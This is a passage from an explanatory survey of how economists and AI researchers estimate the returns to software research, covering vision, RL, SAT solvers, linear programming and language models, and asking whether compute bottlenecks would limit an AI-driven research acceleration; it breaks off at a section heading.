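Stockfish's developers measured its strength hundreds of times in a decade, but most software fields have at best an average rate of progress, calculated by comparing older and newer programs. Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research in four such fields. The two AI fields are computer vision, which here means classifying images with neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. The other two are SAT solvers, which test whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and linear programming, which finds the best solution to problems such as scheduling when the goal and all the constraints are linear.

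Erdil and his co-authors measured research input by counting unique authors of papers on each subject in OpenAlex, an open database that labels scholarly works by concept. For three of the fields, they used the labels "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming". For vision, they counted only papers with both the "computer vision" label and the "deep learning" label (the training of neural networks with many layers). In the table, the doubling times for the number of authors are calculated from the efficiency rates and the published ratios of the two growth rates.

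| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

All four rates are historical, and the most recent period ended in 2022.

The choice of labels affects the results. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, so the number of authors with both labels grew several hundredfold in ten years. Many of them had probably worked on vision before and changed methods. A count of all vision researchers would have grown more slowly and given a higher r. The linear programming label probably covers many people who only apply the technique, and it misses developers of commercial solvers who do not publish. Erdil and his co-authors say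 they have too little data to choose between input measures by fit.

### Bayesian estimation from one observation

Erdil and his co-authors use the version of the Jones law with normally distributed shocks that they also fitted to US productivity. The model has four unknown parameters: λ, β, the overall speed θ and the size of the shocks σ. A single growth rate cannot determine all four, so maximum likelihood has no unique answer. Bayesian estimation starts from a probability distribution over the parameters, called the prior, and shifts probability towards values that make the observed growth rate more likely. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

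For λ and β, Erdil and his co-authors chose independent half-Cauchy priors with a scale of one:

p(x) = 2 / [π(1 + x²)], for x > 0

This distribution has a median of one and a very long tail, with 90% of its probability between 0.078 and 12.7. It therefore rules out very little except negative values. The reciprocal of a half-Cauchy variable is also half-Cauchy, so λ/β has the same distribution as the product of two such variables. The implied prior on r is:

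p(r) = (4/π²) × ln r / (r² − 1)

Its median is also one, so the model assigns equal probability to returns above and below the threshold before using any data. The 90% interval runs from 0.027 to 37.5, a 1,400-fold range.

The other two parameters, θ and σ, depend on the units of measurement. Erdil and his co-authors set A and I to one at the start of each period and chose 1/(r g_I) as the unit of time, where g_I is the average growth rate of the number of authors. On a balanced growth path, A grows at the rate r g_I, so under the prior, each field should start out growing at roughly that rate. In these units, σ also has a half-Cauchy prior, as does θ after an adjustment that keeps A above zero.

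The next step is to calculate the likelihood of the final recorded efficiency under each combination of parameters, given the starting level and the author counts. In linear programming, the number of authors grew about 4.3-fold while efficiency grew ninefold. On a balanced path without shocks, efficiency would grow by a factor of 4.3^r, which is 4.3 if r is 1, about nine if r is 1.5, and more than 300 if r is 4. The ninefold growth is therefore evidence for values of r near 1.5. An r of 4 remains possible, but only with bad luck or an unusually slow start.

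The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Erdil and his co-authors drew many combinations of parameters from it and calculated λ/β for each. The table gives the median of these values and the range containing the middle 90%, beside the simple ratio of growth rates.

| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
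| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians exceed one, but only the SAT interval lies entirely above one, so the estimated chance that r is below one in that field is less than 5%. The intervals for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming include one. The chance that r exceeds one is between 75% and 95% for vision and reinforcement learning, and a little over half for linear programming. Epoch AI summarizes the finding as "not statistically significant" for the whole group, but that description fits only the three fields other than SAT.

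The medians are close to the simple ratios because the prior assumes roughly balanced growth, the same assumption that justifies the ratio. All the medians are slightly to moderately lower than the ratios, probably because the model also allows for fields that started fast and then slowed, as Stockfish did.

### Why r narrows more than λ and β

One observation shrinks the uncertainty about r much more than the uncertainty about the two exponents, λ and β. For each exponent, the ratio of the upper to the lower end of the 90% interval falls from about 160 under the prior to between 18 and 29 in the posteriors. For r, the ratio falls from 1,400 to between 3 and 13.

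This is because steady growth can be used to estimate only the ratio of the exponents. In computer vision, the observation makes ratios far from 1.44 unlikely but does little to distinguish between pairs of exponents with that ratio. The intervals for λ and β narrow mainly because a very large λ now requires a large β as well, and the prior makes it unlikely that both are extreme.

The separate estimates of λ therefore deserve little weight. Their medians range from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, although economists usually expect λ to be below one. If the SAT figure were right, doubling the number of authors would make progress more than four times as fast.

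The interval for r is narrower for fields that advanced further. At the measured rates, vision efficiency rose about 10,000-fold over its period, and the upper end of its interval is three times the lower end. Linear programming improved only ninefold, and the upper end of its interval is almost 13 times the lower end. A chance discovery or a fast start could account for much of a ninefold gain, but much less of a 10,000-fold gain.

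### How the assumed time scale affects r

With half-Cauchy priors, the choice of time unit implies a strong assumption about how fast each field was moving at the start, even though the priors may look neutral. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice has a significant effect when there is only one observation. If progress is much slower than the prior implies, diminishing returns account for part of the shortfall in the model, which lowers the estimate of r.

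Suppose an analyst expected linear programming to start out improving by 50% a year, but the recorded average is about 12%. The field may always have been slow, which would mean a small θ, or it may have started fast and slowed because ideas soon became harder to find, which would mean a large β. A single average cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the posterior gives some weight to both, and r comes out lower than for an analyst who had expected 12% from the start.

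With only one growth rate per field, no data remain for testing the model. For Stockfish, Erdil and his co-authors could check whether test counts helped to predict later measurements. In these four fields, a model in which efficiency improves at a fixed rate regardless of how many people work on it would fit the single observation equally well. The estimates of r thus assume that the number of authors drives progress, and that other influences, such as ideas from neighbouring fields, do not distort the result. Erdil and his co-authors say the conclusions are of little value if the model is wrong. They still prefer the method to the simple ratio, which depends on the same model and gives no measure of uncertainty.

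### How reliable the efficiency rates are

The model allows for random shocks to progress but treats each measured rate as exact. If the number of authors stays the same, the simple ratio is inversely proportional to the doubling time of efficiency, so measuring the doubling time at half its true value would double the ratio.

The SAT rate has the weakest basis, although it produces the only interval that lies above one. It comes from an experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each. The old solvers on the new computer solved between 71 and 93, and the new solvers on the old computer solved between 77 and 106. Fichte and his co-authors concluded that algorithms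 had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Erdil and his co-authors inferred a doubling time rather than estimating it. They assumed that algorithms had kept pace with Moore's law, which they took to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. But the number of solved problems is a poor measure of speed. Twenty years of better hardware raised the score of the oldest solver, Grasp, only from 73 to 76, but raised that of another solver, siege, from 37 to 93.

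Hardware may also have improved much less than Moore's law suggests. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same optimization software on a Pentium III and a modern desktop processor and found that the modern one was about 20 times faster on average. Over 20 years, that is a doubling every 4.6 years. The comparison is rough because the SAT experiment used different machines and programs. If SAT algorithms only matched this slower rate, the simple ratio would fall from 4.17 to about 1.8. If the whole interval shrank in proportion, its lower end would drop to about 0.55. But "at least as much" is a lower limit, so algorithms may have improved faster than hardware.

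The vision rate rests on more data but is also uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) modelled the accuracy of image classifiers as a function of training compute, the amount of data and publication year. It estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. Across that interval, the simple ratio falls from about 3.7 to 0.5, a wider range than the published interval for r. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to detect changes in it.

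An earlier estimate would put vision below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.82 if growth in authors is kept the same. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think this method understates progress because AlexNet's accuracy is easy to reach by modern standards. In their own model, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% but less than a month for 88%, because early algorithms would have needed enormous amounts of computing to reach 88%.

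In reinforcement learning, the result depends on which program is used as the benchmark. Dorner (2021), *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, used published training curves to compare how much practice different programs needed to reach a fixed score on 57 Atari video games. The practice needed to match DQN, a program from 2015, halved every 11 months. For three later benchmark programs, the halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months. Using 18 months instead of 11 lowers the simple ratio from 1.66 to almost exactly one. Dorner also found little improvement in 2016 and no further gain on the full set of games after 2018.

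For linear programming, Koch and colleagues compared the best of three solvers from around 2001 with the best of five from around 2020, running both generations on the same modern computer. The newer software was about nine times as fast on average, but results varied widely between problems. The average excludes problems that the old solvers could not finish, so Koch and his co-authors consider it an underestimate. They also warn that including such problems and raising the time limit could produce any desired speed-up.

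A single average also doesn't show changes in the rate. Koch and his co-authors cite earlier studies that found a roughly thousandfold gain from linear programming algorithms between 1987 and 2001. The studies used different problems, but the gain over the next two decades was only ninefold, which suggests that progress slowed sharply. As with US productivity, such a slowdown is a reason to think the simple ratio, here 1.51, is too high.

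Newer work shows that linear programming solvers have continued to improve. As of 2020, Koch and his co-authors knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs). *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes GPU acceleration among recent advances, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a GPU solver that is several times as fast as an earlier one, cuPDLP. That result compares two GPU solvers, so it cannot update the ninefold figure, which compares the best solvers of two periods. For the harder problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites speed-ups of a thousandfold to a millionfold since the early 2000s, but these combine gains from algorithms and hardware.

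The four fields may also have been unusually successful, since researchers are more likely to measure progress where there has been some. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 survey by Sherry and Thompson, which found little or no improvement in around half of all algorithm families. If the number of researchers grew in those fields too, the returns to research there would be close to zero.

The argument for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the computing needed to run a program, which only the SAT and linear programming rates track. The vision rate tracks the computing needed for training, and the reinforcement learning rate tracks the amount of practice needed, which a developer can sometimes reduce by using more computing. Epoch AI considers it very plausible that returns to software research exceed one, but gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate of 0.825 because the chess data are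 better.

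## Language models, with papers or laboratory resources as the input

The debate about self-sustaining acceleration mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made two estimates of r, the returns to research on these models. Both assume that training efficiency roughly triples every year. The estimate is above one when they measure research input by counting published papers, and about 0.96 when they combine OpenAI's staff and computing.

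### Counting papers

The first estimate follows the Bayesian method that Erdil and colleagues applied to computer vision and reinforcement learning. Ho and Whitfill counted the papers in OpenAlex labeled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Counting papers instead of authors gives more weight to researchers who publish more.

The median r for language models is above one, as is its entire 90% interval. Taken at face value, this supports self-sustaining acceleration more clearly than the results for vision and reinforcement learning, which have lower medians. But the intervals for the three fields overlap a great deal, so the difference between them may be noise. Ho and Whitfill write that dividing all their estimates by three, a possible discount for a fixed stock of computing, puts every one below one, so the median for language models must be below three.

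A paper count is a rough measure of this research. Many people at AI companies train and test models without publishing, and if their number grew faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower than the estimate. The double label has the opposite effect, as it did for vision. It makes the count start from a low base, which exaggerates its growth, so the true r is higher.

### Counting OpenAI's staff and computing

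The second estimate uses the resources of a single company from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025. Ho and Whitfill write research input as F(L, K), where L is the labour of researchers and K is experimental compute, the computing that tests research ideas. If a 1% increase in K raises F by ε_K percent, and doubling both inputs doubles F, then a 1% increase in L raises F by 1 − ε_K percent. On a balanced growth path, this gives:

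r = g_A / [ε_K g_K + (1 − ε_K) g_L]

This is the simple ratio of growth rates, with a weighted average of two inputs in the denominator. Ho and Whitfill measure growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so 0.69 is a doubling and 1.1 is a tripling.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing, g_K | 1.3 (3.7-fold a year) | OpenAI's yearly spending on computing |
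| Growth of staff, g_L | 0.85 (2.3-fold a year) | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Weight of computing, ε_K | 0.67 | Computing's share of research spending |
| Growth of efficiency, g_A | 1.1 (threefold a year) | Estimates of training efficiency |

Research input therefore grows by about 1.15 log points a year (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), and r is about 0.96 (1.1/1.15).

The weight comes from the standard economic result that in competitive markets an input's elasticity equals its share of costs. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on computing and one-third on staff. If an extra dollar produced more research when spent on computing, the company would gain by moving money there until the advantage disappeared. At that point, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research in either use. Increasing computing by 1% costs twice as much as increasing staff by 1%, so it adds twice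 as much research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if a company does not minimize its costs, its spending still reflects its beliefs about what each input contributes. A shortage of chips would also break the rule, because if OpenAI wanted more computing than it could buy, the true weight on computing was higher than its share of costs.

OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity and defining research more broadly raises the share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill average the two shares. The choice of share has little effect on r, which is 0.99 with a weight of 0.59 and 0.93 with a weight of 0.75. Leaving computing out altogether would raise r to 1.1/0.85, or 1.29.

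The growth rates are less certain than the weight. OpenAI's staff includes many people who do no research. Spending on computing grows at the same rate as computing itself only if prices stay constant. If computing became 25% cheaper each year, it would have grown by 1.59 log points instead of 1.3, and r would be 0.82. Newer data also give somewhat different rates. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending grew threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. With the other values unchanged, r would be 1.08 for threefold growth and 0.91 for fourfold growth.

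The formula also requires progress at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider this plausible but call the evidence weak. They suggest progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the ratio understates r. It also tends to understate r after a jump in research input, like OpenAI's after 2022.

### Research outside the count

Counts of language papers and measures of a laboratory's resources both omit spillovers, which are ideas from outside the field or company. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, commonly uses "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Similarly, OpenAI's employees read and build on academic research that isn't included in measures of the company's staff and computing.

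Ho and Whitfill think these omissions probably bias r downwards. AI companies were almost doubling their staff each year, and OpenAI had more than doubled its stock of computing in the previous year. Universities probably grew much more slowly, and their share of notable models had fallen. Including universities would therefore reduce the measured growth in input for the same progress, which would raise the estimate of r.

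Even a small contribution from outside research would change the conclusion drawn from the second estimate. If outside research grew by 20% a year (0.18 log points) and had a weight of only about 5% in total research input, input growth would fall from 1.15 to 1.1 and r would rise to one. With a weight of one-half, r would be about 1.65. These weights are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one.

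Widening the count to include all papers on computer vision would add work that had no effect on the output, because most of them have nothing to do with language models. For academic research, Ho and Whitfill could not find out how much computing universities had used over time. In favor of the narrow count, they say that ideas from outside the large companies may be less useful if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models.

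Purchased data could bias the estimate in the other direction. AI companies buy training data from specialized suppliers such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion. If this spending grew faster than staff and computing, total input grew by more than 1.15 log points a year and the true r is below 0.96.

### Published rates of progress

The rate of progress affects r far more than the weight on computing does. Cunningham and colleagues list five published rates for language models. They attribute two to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The other three come from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), and the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026).

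The table holds input growth at 1.15 and varies only the rate of progress. The last column is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain divided by 1.15, a calculation rather than a published result.

| Source of the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stages of training | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5x | Pretraining | 0.35 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 2.5x | Pretraining | 0.80 |
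| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | Pretraining | 0.96 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5x | Whole stack | 1.09 |
| Ho's Epoch AI essay | 10x | Whole stack | 2.00 |

The threshold is a gain of 3.16x a year, in the middle of the list. Gundlach and colleagues give 2.1x instead of 2.5x for large models, which would lower r to 0.65.

Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. The "whole stack" covers both stages, so its efficiency can rise faster than pretraining efficiency alone. OpenAI's staff and computing serve both stages, but the threefold rate used to estimate r at 0.96 covers only pretraining. The estimate therefore divides part of the output by all of the input, which makes r too low.

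Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models, relating each one's performance to its size, the amount of its training data and its date. They assumed that efficiency grows exponentially with time. Ho's table of published estimates lists a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year for the rate of efficiency growth. At the same input growth, r could be anywhere from 0.35 to 3.6.

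The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If companies with more computing also have better methods, the model cannot properly separate the two advantages. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate up or down, and that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the estimate. Dividing the log growth rate by nine would reduce r to about 0.1. Ho, whose paper Whitfill is criticizing, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

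Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also used a statistical model. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as 3.5x a year for the whole stack, while Ho lists the same paper at 3x a year, "mostly pre-training", with a 95% interval of 2x to 40x. The two descriptions imply values of r on opposite sides of 1. They disagree about what the estimate covers because newer models' scores include some gains from post-training, but developers publish little about how much computing that stage uses.

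Another approach is to choose a level of ability and record how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. This makes fewer assumptions but usually leaves only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that over a year would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. More careful applications give estimates between several-fold and twentyfold a year.

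Ho's 10x is a judgement based on these estimates and a few case studies. His 80% interval is 2x to 50x, which corresponds to an r of 0.6 to 3.4. In one case study, gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model, scores much higher on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, which was trained with the same amount of compute. From that test, he infers a gain of only 2x to 5x a year. For post-training, he cites an estimate of 3x a year from Anthropic, which the company calls informal and does not explain. He also cites a rough tenfold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

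Estimates of r depend on the logarithm of the yearly gain, so raising that gain from 3x to 10x multiplies them by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho writes that the increase should be several-fold, which is too high.

Estimates with similar rates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Two measure the computing needed for training, and the third measures the cost of running a finished model, which is the quantity the feedback argument requires. Ho and Whitfill note that training efficiency can substitute for this quantity only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

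### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Most estimates of progress are based on the assumption that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of computing at every model size. If a new method halves the computing a small model needs, for example, it should also halve the computing a large one needs. Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate different rates of progress for small and large models, tested this assumption with experiments on small language models.

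One study removed individual features of a modern Transformer, such as its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most features saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold, so multiplying the savings from individual inventions can greatly overstate their combined effect.

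They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20 million for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 trailed the modern version by about the same factor at every size.

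Gundlach and his co-authors then extrapolated to a training run of about 10^22 calculations, which matches the 2023 trend for notable models, not the steeper trend for the top models. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data contributed another factor of 3.7, which they calculated from published formulas by assuming that developers switched from an older rule to this one. The gains that do not depend on scale contributed a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. The first two factors, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of the 3,360-fold gain.

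For a training run of about 10^16 calculations, tiny by current standards, the gain over a decade could be only twentyfold, or 1.35x a year, which is less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. With input growth of 1.15, the same inventions would give an r of about 0.26 at this scale and 0.65 on the trend that reaches 10^22 calculations in 2023.

The choice of the older model for comparison matters just as much. If a company trains a Transformer every year with the same algorithm but 4.1 times as much computing as the year before, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the advantage of Transformers increases with scale. This gives an r of 0.42. Relative to a simpler Transformer, the model stays twice as efficient every year, which gives an r of zero.

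Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates of r therefore came from spending more on training. This matters because self-sustaining acceleration requires progress on a fixed stock of computing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which only more training compute can raise it.

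The experiments do not establish how strong this effect is at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with fewer than 10^17 calculations and extrapolated to more than 10^22, a factor of over 100,000. They warn that the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, which better settings might have improved. Ho finds scale dependence a persuasive but incomplete explanation. He notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, and that better data could explain this more easily than scale dependence can.

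Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, but they question what it implies for a future in which computing is fixed. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they had a fixed amount of computing, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. There is no record of a period when the leading companies faced that constraint.

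In his Epoch AI essay, Ho weighs the faster rate of progress against its dependence on scale. He considers self-sustaining acceleration less likely than he did before but does not rule it out.

### Experiments on the causes of progress

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on existing data would add little. They also doubt that the Jones law applies when research input grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law puts no limit on parallel work, so enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current level of software limits the effect of additional research, but this equation is harder to estimate.

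The law also doesn't distinguish between more researchers and better ones. If doubling an AI system's intelligence helps research more than doubling the number of copies, estimates based on headcounts understate the feedback. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring output by intelligence would lower r.

Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments instead. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much each contributes. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. They also want tests of whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, a question that Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats as central to the debate. Few organizations can afford a full test of this last kind, because it requires a training run at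 the scale of the largest models.

The scaling experiments of Gundlach and his co-authors partly answer that last question, though only for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have since addressed the first. They compared model designs ranging from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and data sets ranging from a 2019 collection of web pages linked on Reddit to a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. They found that better data contributed more to progress than better model designs did, but caution that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

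If most progress comes from data, adding automated researchers might help less, and Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could make them less confident in self-sustaining acceleration. But AI systems can also filter data, check answers and build practice environments for other systems. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow this acceleration without stopping it.

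In a July 2026 experiment, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, directly measured the returns to spending on automated research. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it does not give a value of r for language models in general.

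In September 2026, Cunningham and his co-authors still wanted to see the experiment with random budgets done. It would vary both staff and computing, which is expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. An even cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

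## Whether scarce compute limits what extra researchers can add

Software for language models improved while AI companies were also buying far more computing. Estimates of r, the returns to research, may therefore include gains that came from the extra computing rather than from researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this biases r upwards, so r would be lower if computing were fixed or grew slowly.

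Extra computing lets researchers run more experiments, and it makes possible the large training runs in which methods such as the Transformer save the most compute. Both contributions would stop if the stock of computers were fixed.

Automating AI research would multiply the number of researchers but not the experimental compute they share. More researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try ideas on small models first. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, most of the new researchers would be waiting to run theirs. Economists describe these possibilities with production functions that combine labour L and experimental compute K into one research input.

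### The discount under Cobb-Douglas

The simplest such function is the Cobb-Douglas function:

I = K^γ L^(1−γ)

The exponents are the weights of compute and labour, which stay the same however much of either a company already has.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and K stays fixed. The supply of labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software, A, so research input grows with A^(1−γ) instead of A. In the Jones law, the growth rate of A then varies with A^((1−γ)λ−β). It rises as A rises only if (1 − γ)λ is greater than β, or equivalently:

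(1 − γ) r > 1

Fixed compute therefore multiplies r by the weight of labour. With a labour weight of 0.33, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for language models falls to about 0.32. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 34% longer than the last, compared with 2% when r is 0.96. To pass the threshold, r would have to exceed three before being multiplied by the labour weight. At the growth in inputs that Ho and Whitfill used, efficiency would have to grow about 33-fold a year, more than three times the fastest published rate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

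Estimates that count only staff should be reduced by more. Multiplying the staff-only estimate for OpenAI, 1.29, by 0.33 gives 0.43, which is still too high because OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff. Eth and Davidson adjust for compute in a similar way in the estimate they produced for the research group Forethought.

The discount accounts only for the compute used for experiments, not for gains that depended on larger training runs, so the true figure with compute held fixed could be even lower.

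### The ceiling when compute and labour are complements

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function drops this assumption:

I = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists call the inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. At σ = 1, the function reduces to Cobb-Douglas. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

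The table shows how much research input increases when labour grows and compute stays fixed. It assumes equal weights on labour and compute and measures both relative to their starting levels.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 3.7 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | no limit | no limit |

For any σ below one, the labour term vanishes as L grows, and research input approaches a ceiling of (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, where γ is the weight of compute. With equal weights, unlimited labour raises research input about fivefold at σ = 0.70 and sixfold at σ = 0.72. Raising γ to 0.67 lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.70 to about 2.5. The rate of progress rises by even less when λ is below one, so with λ = 0.6, five times the research input makes progress only 2.6 times as fast.

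Research input can't grow past the ceiling, so a positive β eventually slows progress however large r is. Progress could still accelerate for a while. At σ = 0.7 and equal weights, labour's weight starts at 0.5, so an r above two is enough at first. After a hundredfold increase in labour, its weight falls to 0.12, and r would have to exceed eight. With σ above one, labour's weight instead rises towards one, and the r needed for acceleration falls back towards one.

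The value of 0.7 comes from a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval of how readily US manufacturing plants substitute between workers and capital such as machinery. Davidson disputes that a figure from factories applies to AI research. In a paper with Chan and colleagues, he suggests that AI researchers might get round a shortage of compute by extrapolating better from small experiments or by writing better software so that each experiment uses less compute. They might also switch to approaches that need less compute, or improve some algorithms without running experiments. Extra workers on an assembly line, by contrast, can't usually redesign production to need fewer machines.

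Chan and his co-authors also note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. A hundredfold increase in labour is far outside that range. This is a reason to distrust the models' ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

### Estimating σ from the spending of four companies

A direct estimate for AI research requires data from AI companies. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assembles such data for OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023–2024). It reports 27 yearly observations, but these years add up to only 25.

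Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If companies minimize their costs, so that an extra dollar adds the same amount of research in either use, a CES function implies:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company uses 2^σ times as much compute per employee. At σ = 1 it uses twice as much, so the split of its budget between compute and employees stays the same. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with a regression that gives each company its own constant, so permanent differences between companies do not affect the result.

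They had to construct most of the data:

| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu obtained it |
|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which do not separate researchers from other employees |
| Wages | Staff costs divided by headcount for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise salaries of mid-level research scientists from job postings, salary websites and news reports |
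| Price of compute | Rental prices of graphics processors at each company's cloud provider, divided by the calculations they perform |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models, added up by year |
| Experimental compute | One-third of training compute |

Wages and compute prices are in 2023 dollars. To build the price series, Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and the H100 in 2024. In years without a major model release, they carried forward the previous year's training compute.

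They call experimental compute their coarsest variable. They took the ratio of experimental to training compute, one to three, from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The estimates may differ because the same work was classified differently, since much of what a company records as training could be experimental.

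A constant error in this ratio would not bias the regression, because taking logarithms makes it part of each company's intercept, but a change in the ratio over the decade would bias it. If compute for experiments grew faster than compute for training, compute per employee rose faster than the series shows, and the estimated σ is too low.

### Why frontier experiments reverse the result

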